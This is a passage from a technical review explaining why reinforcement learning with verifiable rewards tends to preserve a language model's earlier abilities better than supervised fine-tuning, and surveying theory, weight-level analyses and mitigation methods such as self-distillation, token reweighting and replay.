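Chen and colleagues start their explanation from the finding that reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour better than SFT, although the textbook account of KL divergence predicts the opposite. SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises a model for missing anything that the target does. Textbooks therefore call it mode-covering, a mode being a peak in a distribution, which suggests that SFT should hold on to old behaviour. Reverse KL, KL(model‖target), is called mode-seeking because it lets the model concentrate on one peak and ignore the others, which suggests that reinforcement learning should abandon old behaviour.

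They tested this with bell curves on a line. The ideal final distribution has an old peak at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, with the other 25%. Forward KL trains on samples from the new peak, as in SFT, while reverse KL trains on samples from the model. They measured forgetting as the loss of overlap between the model's curve and the old peak, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The textbook view was right when the model was a single bell curve that started on the old peak. By the time the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, forward KL had lost 0.64 of the old overlap and reverse KL had lost 0.70. A single curve has to move off the old peak to reach the new one, but forward KL widens the curve, so more of it stays over the old peak.

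The result changed when the model started with two peaks, one near the old target at −3.5 and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare peak to 3.5 and barely changed the old one. Forward KL first stretched the spare peak and then shifted probability away from the old one, which reduced the overlap with the old target by 0.12. Lowering the learning rate for forward KL from 0.15 to 0.01 reduced the forgetting, but the model failed to learn the new peak.

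The textbook intuition fails because forward KL covers only the modes that appear in the training data. If those data contain only the new task, SFT does not penalize the model for losing probability on other modes.

Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the curve with two peaks, because it already has many kinds of behaviour that training can adapt. That is plausible, but the result depends on this assumption and on how far the spare peak has to move, which is 3 units in the main simulation. As the distance grew from 4 to 6 units, training with reverse KL also lost more of the old peak, so reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting when the new task is unlike anything the model already does.

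Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove several theorems about such mixtures. Let a be the share of old behaviour in the ideal distribution and b its share in the model. If the old and new behaviours don't overlap, the forward KL on new data alone is

ln[1/(1−b)] + a term for how well the model fits the new behaviour.

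The first part is 1.39 when b = 0.75, 0.69 when b = 0.5, and zero only when b = 0. SFT therefore lowers its loss by removing the old behaviour completely, even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly. The SFT loss is lowest at b = 0 for any two different distributions, including ones that overlap.

Reverse KL towards the full mixture is lowest at b = a, so the old behaviour keeps its proper share. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also bound how strongly training pushes an old peak that is already in the right place. For bell curves of equal width, the bound shrinks with exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.011 at 6, so learning something very different barely disturbs the old peak.

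As Liang and colleagues point out, these theorems compare two different targets as well as two directions of KL. The SFT target contains only the new behaviour, while the reinforcement learning target also includes the old. Exchanging the targets reverses the result, so in this model the old behaviour survives because the target contains it. Forward KL keeps a share λ of the old behaviour if a share λ of the training examples is old, which is why replaying old data helps SFT. Reverse KL towards the new behaviour alone has its minimum at b = 0, just as forward KL does.

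RLVR has such a target only when it uses a KL penalty. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy for a prompt is proportional to π0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the base model's distribution with more weight on rewarded answers. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't include the base model's distribution. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis of TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem, shows that if the KL penalty is too weak, the model can move all its probability to the behaviour with the higher reward. The theorems therefore give a good reason to use a penalty, but they don't explain why GRPO usually retains old abilities without one.

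Training on samples can lose the old behaviour even when the target includes it. If old behaviour makes up 1% of what the model produces, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing none of it. Replacing 5% of the samples with examples of the old behaviour lowers that chance to 2%, and reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient unchanged.

Neither mixture model includes prompts. In a real language model, old and new abilities are mostly responses to different prompts, so the model can keep its ability to translate into French without ever answering a chemistry question with a translation. The mixture models show how learning one behaviour can take probability from another, but not how training on chemistry prompts affects the answers to translation prompts. Explaining that requires a model in which different prompts share weights.

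### Correct answers in a new style

Liang and colleagues use a model of this kind to study whether a teacher's style can cause wrong answers on an old task even when every example is correct. Each question has one of two answers, such as yes or no, and each answer has several wordings, such as "yes" and "correct" or "no" and "incorrect". A prompt is a list of numbers x, and the same rule decides the right answer in every task. The tasks differ in their typical prompts and in which wordings the teacher prefers.

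The model is a linear softmax, so each wording has a list of weights, and its score is the product of those weights with the prompt. Liang and colleagues split the weights for wording w into two parts:

score(w, x) = ⟨m, x⟩ + ⟨d_w, x⟩.

Here m is the average of the weights for all wordings with the same meaning, and d_w is the amount by which this wording differs from that average. The first part carries the meaning and the second carries the style. The model outputs the highest-scoring wording, so it answers yes when

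⟨m_yes − m_no, x⟩ + (largest style score among the yes wordings) − (largest among the no wordings) > 0.

Suppose the right answer is no, and the meaning part favours it by 0.4. Suppose also that the model has learned to prefer "correct" over another way of saying yes, so strongly that "correct" has a style score of 0.6 on this prompt, while the no wordings have style scores of zero. The total then favours "correct" by 0.2, so the model wrongly answers yes.

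SFT and reinforcement learning change the meaning part in the same direction. For a given model and prompt, the reinforcement learning step is smaller because it equals the SFT step multiplied by the probability of a correct answer. The style part, however, behaves differently. If the model starts with no preference among wordings, exact policy gradient gives every wording of an answer the same update, so no preference develops.

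SFT copies the teacher's preference. Averaged over a task's prompts, and leaving aside movement along the direction that decides the answer, one SFT step changes d_w by

(η/2) × (ρ_w − 1/M) × μ,

where η is the learning rate, ρ_w is how often the teacher uses this wording for this answer, M is the number of wordings per answer and μ is the task's average prompt. With two wordings and a teacher who writes "correct" 99% of the time, the change is 0.245ημ. The word gains an advantage on any prompt that resembles the average one, including prompts where the answer is no. Old tasks with similar prompts suffer as well.

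The main theorem starts from a model that gets the old task completely right and has no style preferences. If the new task's average prompt isn't zero and the teacher has a stronger preference for one answer's wordings than for the other's, SFT causes errors on both tasks for a time, while reinforcement learning causes none. The theorem assumes that updates are averaged over the whole distribution of prompts and that policy gradients are computed exactly rather than estimated from sampled answers.

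In a numerical example, SFT's error rate rose from zero to 13.4% on the old task and 19.4% on the new one after about 800 steps. By a million steps, the rates had fallen to 1.25% and 1.81% because the meaning part had grown large enough to outweigh the remaining style preference. The theorem guarantees errors only for the first three steps, and Liang and colleagues prove that the errors eventually disappear if training continues with a small enough learning rate. This rise and fall in errors resembles the dip and recovery that *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports, although a linear model can't establish that the cause is the same.

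Style drift may explain the ParityMNIST result. The five correct digits are in effect five ways of saying "odd" or "even", and SFT on an arbitrary set of labels teaches the model to prefer some of them over others. But style drift doesn't support a simple law linking KL to forgetting, because in the linear model SFT eventually moves ever further from the starting policy while its errors fall towards zero.

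The control experiments support the proposed cause. When Liang and colleagues gave the teacher no preferences, or set the average prompts to zero, the gap between the methods disappeared for averaged updates. With updates from individual examples, SFT still made more errors than reinforcement learning, even with an unbiased teacher. Each example happens to use one wording, and training on it pushes the model towards that wording. A similar effect may explain why Self-SFT forgets so much, since it trains repeatedly on a few sampled answers, even though the model wrote them.

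Real RLVR samples its answers, so it doesn't have the theorem's perfect symmetry. In simulations with REINFORCE, sampling more answers per prompt brought forgetting closer to its level under the exact gradient. A language model also starts with strong preferences about wording, and policy gradient tends to strengthen them. For example, it raised the ratio of "4" to "four" from 6 to about 33. The theorem doesn't cover models that start with such preferences, answers longer than one token, or tasks that follow different rules.

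## What changes inside the network?

A model's abilities share weights, so several groups have compared the weights before and after training to see whether RLVR changes them less than SFT does.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models with the versions they were fine-tuned from. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86.0% of its weights through more than 8,000 steps of GRPO. The researchers suggested that changing fewer weights might be why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better.

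Six of the ten reinforcement learning models in that range were trained on fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, using methods such as DPO, so the figures cover more than RLVR. The figures also depend on the tolerance used to count a weight as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, which is not negligible for a small weight. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for one model trained with PPO but barely changed for DeepSeekMath's GRPO model.

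Reinforcement learning changed few weights, but they were spread across nearly all the weight matrices. The rank of the updates, meaning the number of independent directions in which they act, was more than 99% of the maximum possible.

The researchers then repeated a reinforcement learning run on mathematics, freezing every weight that had ended the first run unchanged. The new model scored 72.2% on 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8% for the model from the first run. Learning mathematics therefore didn't require changing the frozen weights, but the experiment didn't test whether freezing them protected other abilities.

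SFT can also be sparse if the examples resemble the model's own writing. Rejection sampling fine-tuning left 91.2% of the weights in Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left less than 8% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference to sparsity. These results fit the finding that the source of the answers matters most for retention, but they don't show that sparsity is the reason. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT also used rejection sampling and still caused large losses, but its learning rate was high enough that its updates were probably dense.

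### How rounding hides small updates

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. When they repeated the training in the 32-bit format float32, the models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared.

Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.000061 apart, and a weight of 0.01 is stored as the closest one, 0.010010. One training step typically changes a weight by about the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.000003, a step that raises the weight gives 0.010013. The next available number is 0.010071, so the computer rounds back to 0.010010. If it stores only the rounded value, a thousand such steps leave the weight unchanged, although together they should have raised it by 30%.

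A step of 0.00005, the learning rate that Huan and colleagues used for SFT, takes the same weight to 0.010060, which rounds up to 0.010071. Rounding hides changes mainly in large weights, because smaller bfloat16 numbers are closer together. Around 0.0001 the gap is only about 0.0000005, so even the step of 0.000003 shows up immediately.

Many training programs avoid losing these updates by keeping a float32 master copy of the weights and rounding it only when the model runs. Small steps then accumulate, and in the example the rounded weight changes after eleven steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that, with a master copy, more than 99.4% of the rounded weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stayed the same from one GRPO step to the next. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), the share of unchanged weights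 was low in float32, high in 16-bit formats and highest in an 8-bit format.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that rounding can't be the whole explanation, since a widely used training program accumulates updates in float32, so a weight that looks unchanged after a long run must have moved very little in total. Counting weights as unchanged only if they were exactly equal in bfloat16, they found that 36% to 92% were unchanged after RLVR and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. When they raised RLVR's learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning at small learning rates moves weights by only about one bfloat16 step.

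The two accounts are compatible. RLVR, as people usually run it, makes small changes across the network, and rounding makes many of them invisible. It is less clear how much of this is due to RLVR itself. The most closely matched pair in the recount is Huan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3%, but the learning rates of those two runs differed by a factor of 50.

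### Which directions the updates take

Zhu and colleagues argue that the direction of the changes matters more than their number. A weight matrix W turns an input vector into an output vector, and a singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simpler operations:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each term multiplies the input's component along the direction vᵢ by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The principal directions are those with the largest singular values, so the matrix amplifies them most.

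For example, the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) multiplies the first input coordinate by ten and the second by one, so the first coordinate is its principal input direction. If training changes the top row to (10, 1), that direction turns by about 6 degrees and the largest singular value, σ₁, rises from 10 to 10.05. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR barely turned the principal directions and left the singular values almost the same, while SFT changed both much more.

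They explain this in three stages. Each RLVR step changes the model's answers only slightly, which limits how far the weights can move. The structure of the pretrained network then steers the step away from principal directions, where a small change would have a large effect on the output. Finally, rounding hides the smallest changes. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends this account to on-policy distillation.

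The mathematics supports the first stage better than the second. It shows that, in one step, the sine of the angle through which the top k directions turn is at most

‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁),

where ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the update. In the small example the limit is 1/9, or about 6.4 degrees. But the same limit applies to any small update, including one from SFT at a low learning rate, and many small turns can add up. RLVR may turn the principal directions less simply because its updates are smaller.

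Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from its top few directions and called the largest entries in the result "principal weights". RLVR's visible changes fell on principal weights less often than expected by chance, and on small weights more often. Rounding alone would produce some of this pattern, because it hides changes in large weights.

In one experiment, researchers rotated and reordered the internal coordinates of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base, which changed the weights but not the function the network computed. They then compared which weight positions RLVR changed in this model and in an unmodified one. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high in the others, so the base model's weights help determine which positions RLVR changes. However, the rotation also changes which weights are large, so this test doesn't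 separate the effect of the network's geometry from that of rounding.

The other experiment restricted RLVR to half the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 53.8% when only principal weights could change, 55.4% when only the other half could, and 57.4% with no restriction. RLVR seems to learn somewhat less well when it can change only principal weights. Neither experiment measured the model's other abilities, so neither shows that avoiding principal directions protects them.

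### Undoing part of an SFT update

Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the connection with retention more directly. They took models that had finished SFT and cancelled the part of the update that acted on the base model's principal directions:

corrected weights = W₀ + ΔW(I − P₀).

W₀ is the base model's weight matrix, ΔW is the change that SFT made, I is the identity matrix, and P₀ keeps only the part of an input that lies along the principal directions of W₀. For each matrix, P₀ uses just enough of these directions to account for half the sum of W₀'s squared singular values. The correction involves no further training, so any change in the scores comes from removing part of the update.

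With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on mathematics lowered the average score on six other tests by 12.8 points. Bao and colleagues recovered 3.7 of those points by removing the changes along principal directions. The IFEval score fell from 81.9% to 29.1% after SFT and recovered only to 36.8% with this correction. Changes along principal directions therefore cause some of the forgetting, but most of it remained without them.

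Other ways of partly undoing SFT also restored abilities outside mathematics. With Qwen2.5-7B, cancelling the changes along the principal directions raised the six-test average by 2.26 points, and blending the weights from before and after SFT raised it by 2.17. Cancelling the changes along the directions that the base model amplifies least also restored other abilities, as expected, because removing any large part of an update brings the model closer to its starting point. But cancelling the changes along the principal directions improved mathematics more, by 2.85 points, compared with 0.78 for blending and almost nothing for the least amplified directions.

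### Does the amount of change predict forgetting?

In Shenfeld and colleagues' ParityMNIST experiment, KL divergence from the base model predicted forgetting much better (R² = 0.96) than measures taken inside the network did. This is evidence against the idea that forgetting comes from disturbing the network, since models that changed more would then forget more.

| Measure of change | R² |
| --- | --- |
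| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights, scaled by their effect on the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, greatest amplification by the update (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Activations, straight-line distance | 0.55 |

In some training runs the weights changed a lot with little forgetting, while in others small changes came with a lot of forgetting. The size of the change predicts forgetting poorly because some weights affect the model's answers more than others. A weight whose input is nearly always zero, for example, can change greatly without affecting any answer. Scaling the changes by their effect on the old task should correct for this, but the scaling relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes. That may be why the scaled measure still explains little more than half the variation in forgetting.

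Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared a language model's activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. They scored whether paragraphs that were close together in the base model stayed close together, with 1 meaning that they did. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, RLVR scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, so SFT had changed how the model represents text unrelated to the training task. In ParityMNIST, though, training methods that changed activations by the same amount led to different amounts of forgetting. RLVR's stable activations accompany retention, but haven't been shown to cause it.

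### Attention heads and circuits

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (May 2026) looked for the circuit that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses to answer chemistry questions. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. The study considered only attention heads, not the feed-forward blocks that follow them in each layer. Each layer contains several heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and carries information forward from those with high weights.

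To find the circuit, the researchers paired each question with an altered version in which, for example, the answer key or the molecule was different. They then gave every head h a mask value m_h between 0 and 1, and replaced its activation with

(1 − m_h) × (activation on the original question) + m_h × (activation on the altered question).

They adjusted the masks to make a chosen target answer more likely while keeping the sum of the mask values small. A head therefore gets a high value only if swapping its activation helps change the answer, and the heads with high values form the circuit.

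They repeated the search after SFT and after RLVR. Their measure, "differential circuit vulnerability", compares the resulting masks and counts a head as vulnerable if

m_h after SFT < m_h after RLVR − δ,

where δ is a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2, a head with a value of 0.3 after SFT and 0.9 after RLVR would count. This definition picks out only heads that SFT weakened more than RLVR did, so the share of the base circuit that survived each method is fairer evidence.

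The base model's circuit had 297 heads, just over half of the total. The circuit after SFT had about 265 heads and included 52% of the base circuit's heads, while the circuit after RLVR had about 296 and included 68%. Random sets of the same sizes would include about 46% and 51%, so the SFT figure is only about six points above chance. In the runs the researchers tracked over time, SFT had kept 59.0% of the base circuit after two epochs and RLVR had kept 72.5%.

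RLVR preserved more of the circuit, but it learned the chemistry task more slowly than SFT and sometimes fell short on it. This doesn't account for the whole difference in preservation, because among models that scored above 65% on the new task, RLVR still kept 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit. The RLVR model also forgot less even though its KL divergence from the base model was larger, the opposite of what Shenfeld and colleagues' account predicts.

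These results do not establish that circuit preservation causes retention. The circuit is for chemistry, the task being trained, so its survival is weak evidence about the heads that the model needs for programming or common sense. Without a second search on the unchanged base model to measure how much the masks vary by chance, a gap of 13 to 16 points is hard to interpret. The study's description of its method also has RLVR starting from the SFT model, but the retention curves for both methods start at 100%, so it is unclear whether the study compares SFT with RLVR alone or with SFT followed by RLVR.

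Changing the masks shows which heads affect an answer within one model. To show that losing those heads causes forgetting, researchers would need to restore the base model's versions of them in the SFT model and check whether its old abilities return. Bao and colleagues did something similar by applying their correction to one type of matrix at a time. Correcting the attention matrices alone had little effect, while correcting the feed-forward matrices recovered much more, so a study of attention heads may miss much of the damage.

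## Can supervised training be changed so that it forgets less?

Bao and colleagues recovered some lost abilities by undoing part of the SFT update after training, but most of the loss remained. Other researchers have tried to prevent the loss during training by training the model on its own answers, giving some tokens less weight, or mixing in old data. Several of these methods forget much less than ordinary SFT, though they usually require more computation.

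### On-policy distillation and SDFT

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes the answer, and a teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in that answer. As Joshi and colleagues write it, training lowers

loss = Σₜ KL(teacher(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)), with y sampled from the student.

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it generates itself, as in RLVR, but it gets a correction at every token, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single score. The method requires a teacher that is better at the new task, but not a checking program.

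Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) makes the model its own teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, rely on the fact that a model usually does better with a worked example in its prompt. (Shenfeld also led the work on *RL's Razor*.) Each training step has four parts:

1. The student receives only the question and writes one answer.
2. The teacher receives the question, an expert's answer to it and a request to respond in its own way. The trainer runs the teacher over the student's answer to get its probabilities for each next token.
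3. The trainer moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's.

The slow update in the last step is a compromise. Training was stable when the frozen base model was the teacher, but the student learned less. Using the current student as teacher made training unstable because small fluctuations fed back on themselves.

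The researchers derived SDFT using KL(student‖teacher) but found that KL(teacher‖student) worked better in practice. SFT also minimises a KL divergence in this second order, so SDFT's better retention can't come from reversing the order.

The teacher is also a target closer to the original model than the expert's answers are. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the right call 42% of the time without the worked example and every time with it, as expected, since the example contains the call. But KL(π‖π0), which measures divergence from the original model, was only 0.68 nats with the example in the prompt, compared with 1.26 after SFT on the same examples.

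The table gives each method's gain and drop in percentage points, using the same six general tests as *RL's Razor*. "Re-invoke" runs SFT, then a round of on-policy distillation from the base model on general prompts. DFT is a form of SFT that multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability.

| Method | Chemistry, gain | Chemistry, drop | Tool use, gain | Tool use, drop | Medicine, gain | Medicine, drop |
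| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 34.1 | 12.1 | 20.3 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| SFT, then re-invoke | 33.9 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| DFT | 22.7 | 5.3 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| SDFT | 38.1 | 1.0 | 27.7 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

SDFT had the largest gain and the smallest drop on all three tasks. Its overall drop after chemistry training was one point, but its IFEval score fell by 7.5 points, compared with 39 for SFT. The researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, which can favour settings that cause a lot of forgetting.

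Another experiment tested whether a good teacher is enough without on-policy training. On tool use, SFT on answers the teacher had written beforehand beat ordinary SFT but fell short of SDFT.

SDFT can also help a model keep reasoning at length. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes long chains of reasoning, on medical answers that contained none. SFT cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

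*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that models reasoning as a path through a graph. In this model, a hint in the teacher's prompt changes only a few steps of the path, so the student keeps most of its old paths. SFT trains the student on the expert's whole path, which drives the probability of conflicting old paths towards zero, even if they were correct.

SDFT depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. On chemistry questions, it scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but about four points higher with the 7-billion model and seven points higher with the 14-billion model. It also did poorly at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, since the teacher mostly keeps the student's way of writing. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, even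 though only the teacher had a text in its prompt. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss fixed this.

### Feedback in place of an expert's answer

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced in January 2026, applies the same idea where there is a checking program but no expert. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, sample a group of answers, as GRPO does, and check each one. The teacher's prompt then contains a correct answer from the same group or, if there is none, the checker's output, such as the error message from a crashed program. The basic loss is

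loss = Σₜ KL(student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | x, feedback, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

though the researchers replaced this with a symmetric divergence for stability.

In effect, every possible next token gets its own advantage, log(teacher's probability / student's probability). In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is to leave out n. If the teacher gives the faulty token in the range a probability of 0.1 and the student gave it 0.9, that token's advantage is −2.2. Tokens to which both give about the same probability have an advantage near zero.

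With Qwen3-8B, SDPO raised accuracy on recent programming problems by 20.9 points and lowered the average on four other tests by 1.1 points. GRPO gained 13.3 points and lost 1.7, while SFT on correct answers from the initial self-teacher gained 14.8 and lost 2.1. SDPO learned more, but the drops are too similar to establish that it forgets less. All three methods lost most on creative writing, which a checker for programs does not reward. The base model scored 13.7% on that test, and the trained models scored between 8.9% and 11.1%.

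Like SDFT, SDPO works less well with small models. It did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, probably because a model that small makes poor use of the feedback.

### Reducing the weight of some tokens

Generating answers during training is slow. A cheaper approach keeps the fixed examples and changes how strongly each token affects the weights. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give a convenient way to compare such methods. If training aims at a target distribution Q, the gradient of the loss with respect to token k's score (before the softmax turns scores into probabilities) is

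pₖ − Qₖ,

where pₖ is the token's current probability. In SFT, Q is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others.

Suppose the next word in the example is "hence", and the model gives it a probability of 5%. The model might give the other 95% to "so", or its prediction might be uncertain, with the probability spread evenly over 20 words, including "hence". SFT pushes up the score of "hence" with a strength of 0.95 in both cases.

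*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* multiplies each token's loss by H/ln 20, where H is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely next tokens. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, so the loss is reduced more when the model is more certain about the next token.

| Method | Weight when the model is sure of "so" | Push on "hence" | Weight when the model is unsure | Push on "hence" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
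| SFT | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| DFT | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| Entropy-adaptive | 0.066 | 0.063 | 1 | 0.95 |

In the first case, entropy weighting is equivalent to setting a target probability of about 11% for "hence" instead of 100%. DFT can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the probability of the example's token.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* reports results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on mathematics solutions by a larger Qwen model. SFT gained 22.7 points in mathematics and lost an average of 3.2 on three general tests. The entropy-adaptive version gained 21.7 and lost 1.1, while DFT gained only 11.5 and lost 4.1. The entropy-adaptive version's 1.1-point average loss includes a five-point fall on MMLU, partly offset by a two-point rise on a Chinese pronoun test. With the 9-billion-parameter GLM4, SFT gained 5.6 and lost 6.0, while the entropy-adaptive version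 gained 4.9 and lost 3.9.

Xie and colleagues point out a drawback of ignoring improbable tokens. A low probability may mean that the example is badly matched to the model, or that the model lacks the knowledge the example should teach, and DFT gives little signal in either case. Entropy weighting also gives little signal when the model is confidently wrong. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses a different problem with DFT, its tendency to drift, by adding a penalty on KL(π0‖π).

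Proximal SFT limits how far a token's probability can rise at a time. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO's clipping to fixed examples, treating every token as if it had an advantage of 1. Each token's update is weighted by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under a recent copy of the model, and the weight drops to zero once the ratio passes 1.28. The first update to "hence", which starts at 5%, is as strong as in SFT, but the updates stop when its probability reaches 6.4%, until the trainer refreshes the copy. Raising it from 5% to 90% takes about a dozen refreshes.

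They trained two models on long mathematics solutions. The table shows average scores in percent. The seven other tests include IFEval.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Seven other tests | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Proximal SFT after an SFT warm-up | 48.2 | 58.5 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
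| SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |
| Proximal SFT after an SFT warm-up | 38.4 | 53.5 | 33.1 |

Proximal SFT scored about one point lower than ordinary SFT in mathematics but kept most of the model's ability to follow instructions. In the warm-up rows, where training began with ordinary SFT, mathematics scores were slightly higher, but IFEval scores ended as low as with ordinary SFT throughout. Clipping therefore seems to prevent the loss of instruction-following ability but not to reverse it.

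### Replay and low-rank adapters

Replay is the oldest remedy here, and OpenAI's mixing of pretraining text into its preference training was an example of it. A developer who no longer has the original data can let the model write a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, minimise

loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replay text,

where λ sets how much the old material counts. They tried two losses on the replay text. One is ordinary next-token prediction. The other is KL(π0‖π) at each token, which penalises any change in the base model's predictions.

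Given only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated replay text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract, a fairy tale or a Python program. The model was then trained on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. With the KL loss, forgetting on three tests of knowledge and science almost disappeared, whether the replay text came from the model or from another developer's public pretraining data.

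Next-token prediction on the other developer's data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss teaches the model another unfamiliar distribution, whereas the KL loss only keeps the model's predictions on that text close to what they were before. This fits the evidence that unfamiliar wording causes much of the forgetting in SFT. However, all three tests are multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence about abilities such as following instructions.

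Replay also requires spare capacity in the network. A model with 6 million parameters that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with the KL loss, while a model with far less pretraining could learn Spanish without that decline. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this limit may matter in practice.

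If the number of training examples is fixed, each replay example takes the place of one from the new task. In an experiment from *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), where 59 of 256 examples were replay, generated replay reduced forgetting but came with smaller gains on the new task. However, Marek and colleagues found that replay let them use a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, so the model reached the same level on the new task in less time.

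The largest model in this group is Jupiter-N, a version of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super trained further on Welsh, British culture and using a computer terminal. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) reports that about 22% of the training examples were replay, a mix of the base model's own answers and its original training data. Accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on terminal tasks and from 56.0% to 61.3% on a 400-question test of Welsh knowledge. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed at about 94%, and the IFEval score didn't fall.

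This is encouraging evidence from a larger model than the controlled studies used, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replay. The report compares Jupiter-N only with its base model, and training also used a low learning rate and a low-rank adapter. In trial runs with a 4-billion-parameter version, adding replay raised the IFEval score from 86.1% to 88.2%, close to the base model's 88.7%. The mathematics score did not recover. It fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. Drayson warns that other settings also changed between these runs.

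A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix, restricted to a few independent directions. This saves memory, but the model can still lose old abilities because the addition changes the output of each of those matrices. In a test by Marek and colleagues with a 205-million-parameter model, LoRA learned less mathematics than full training and forgot more. They used the same small learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA.

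### Keeping the base model and consulting both

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, from October 2026, works around the forgetting without removing it from the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model answers the query, and the base model then writes the final response. The base model is given the query, the fine-tuned model's answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

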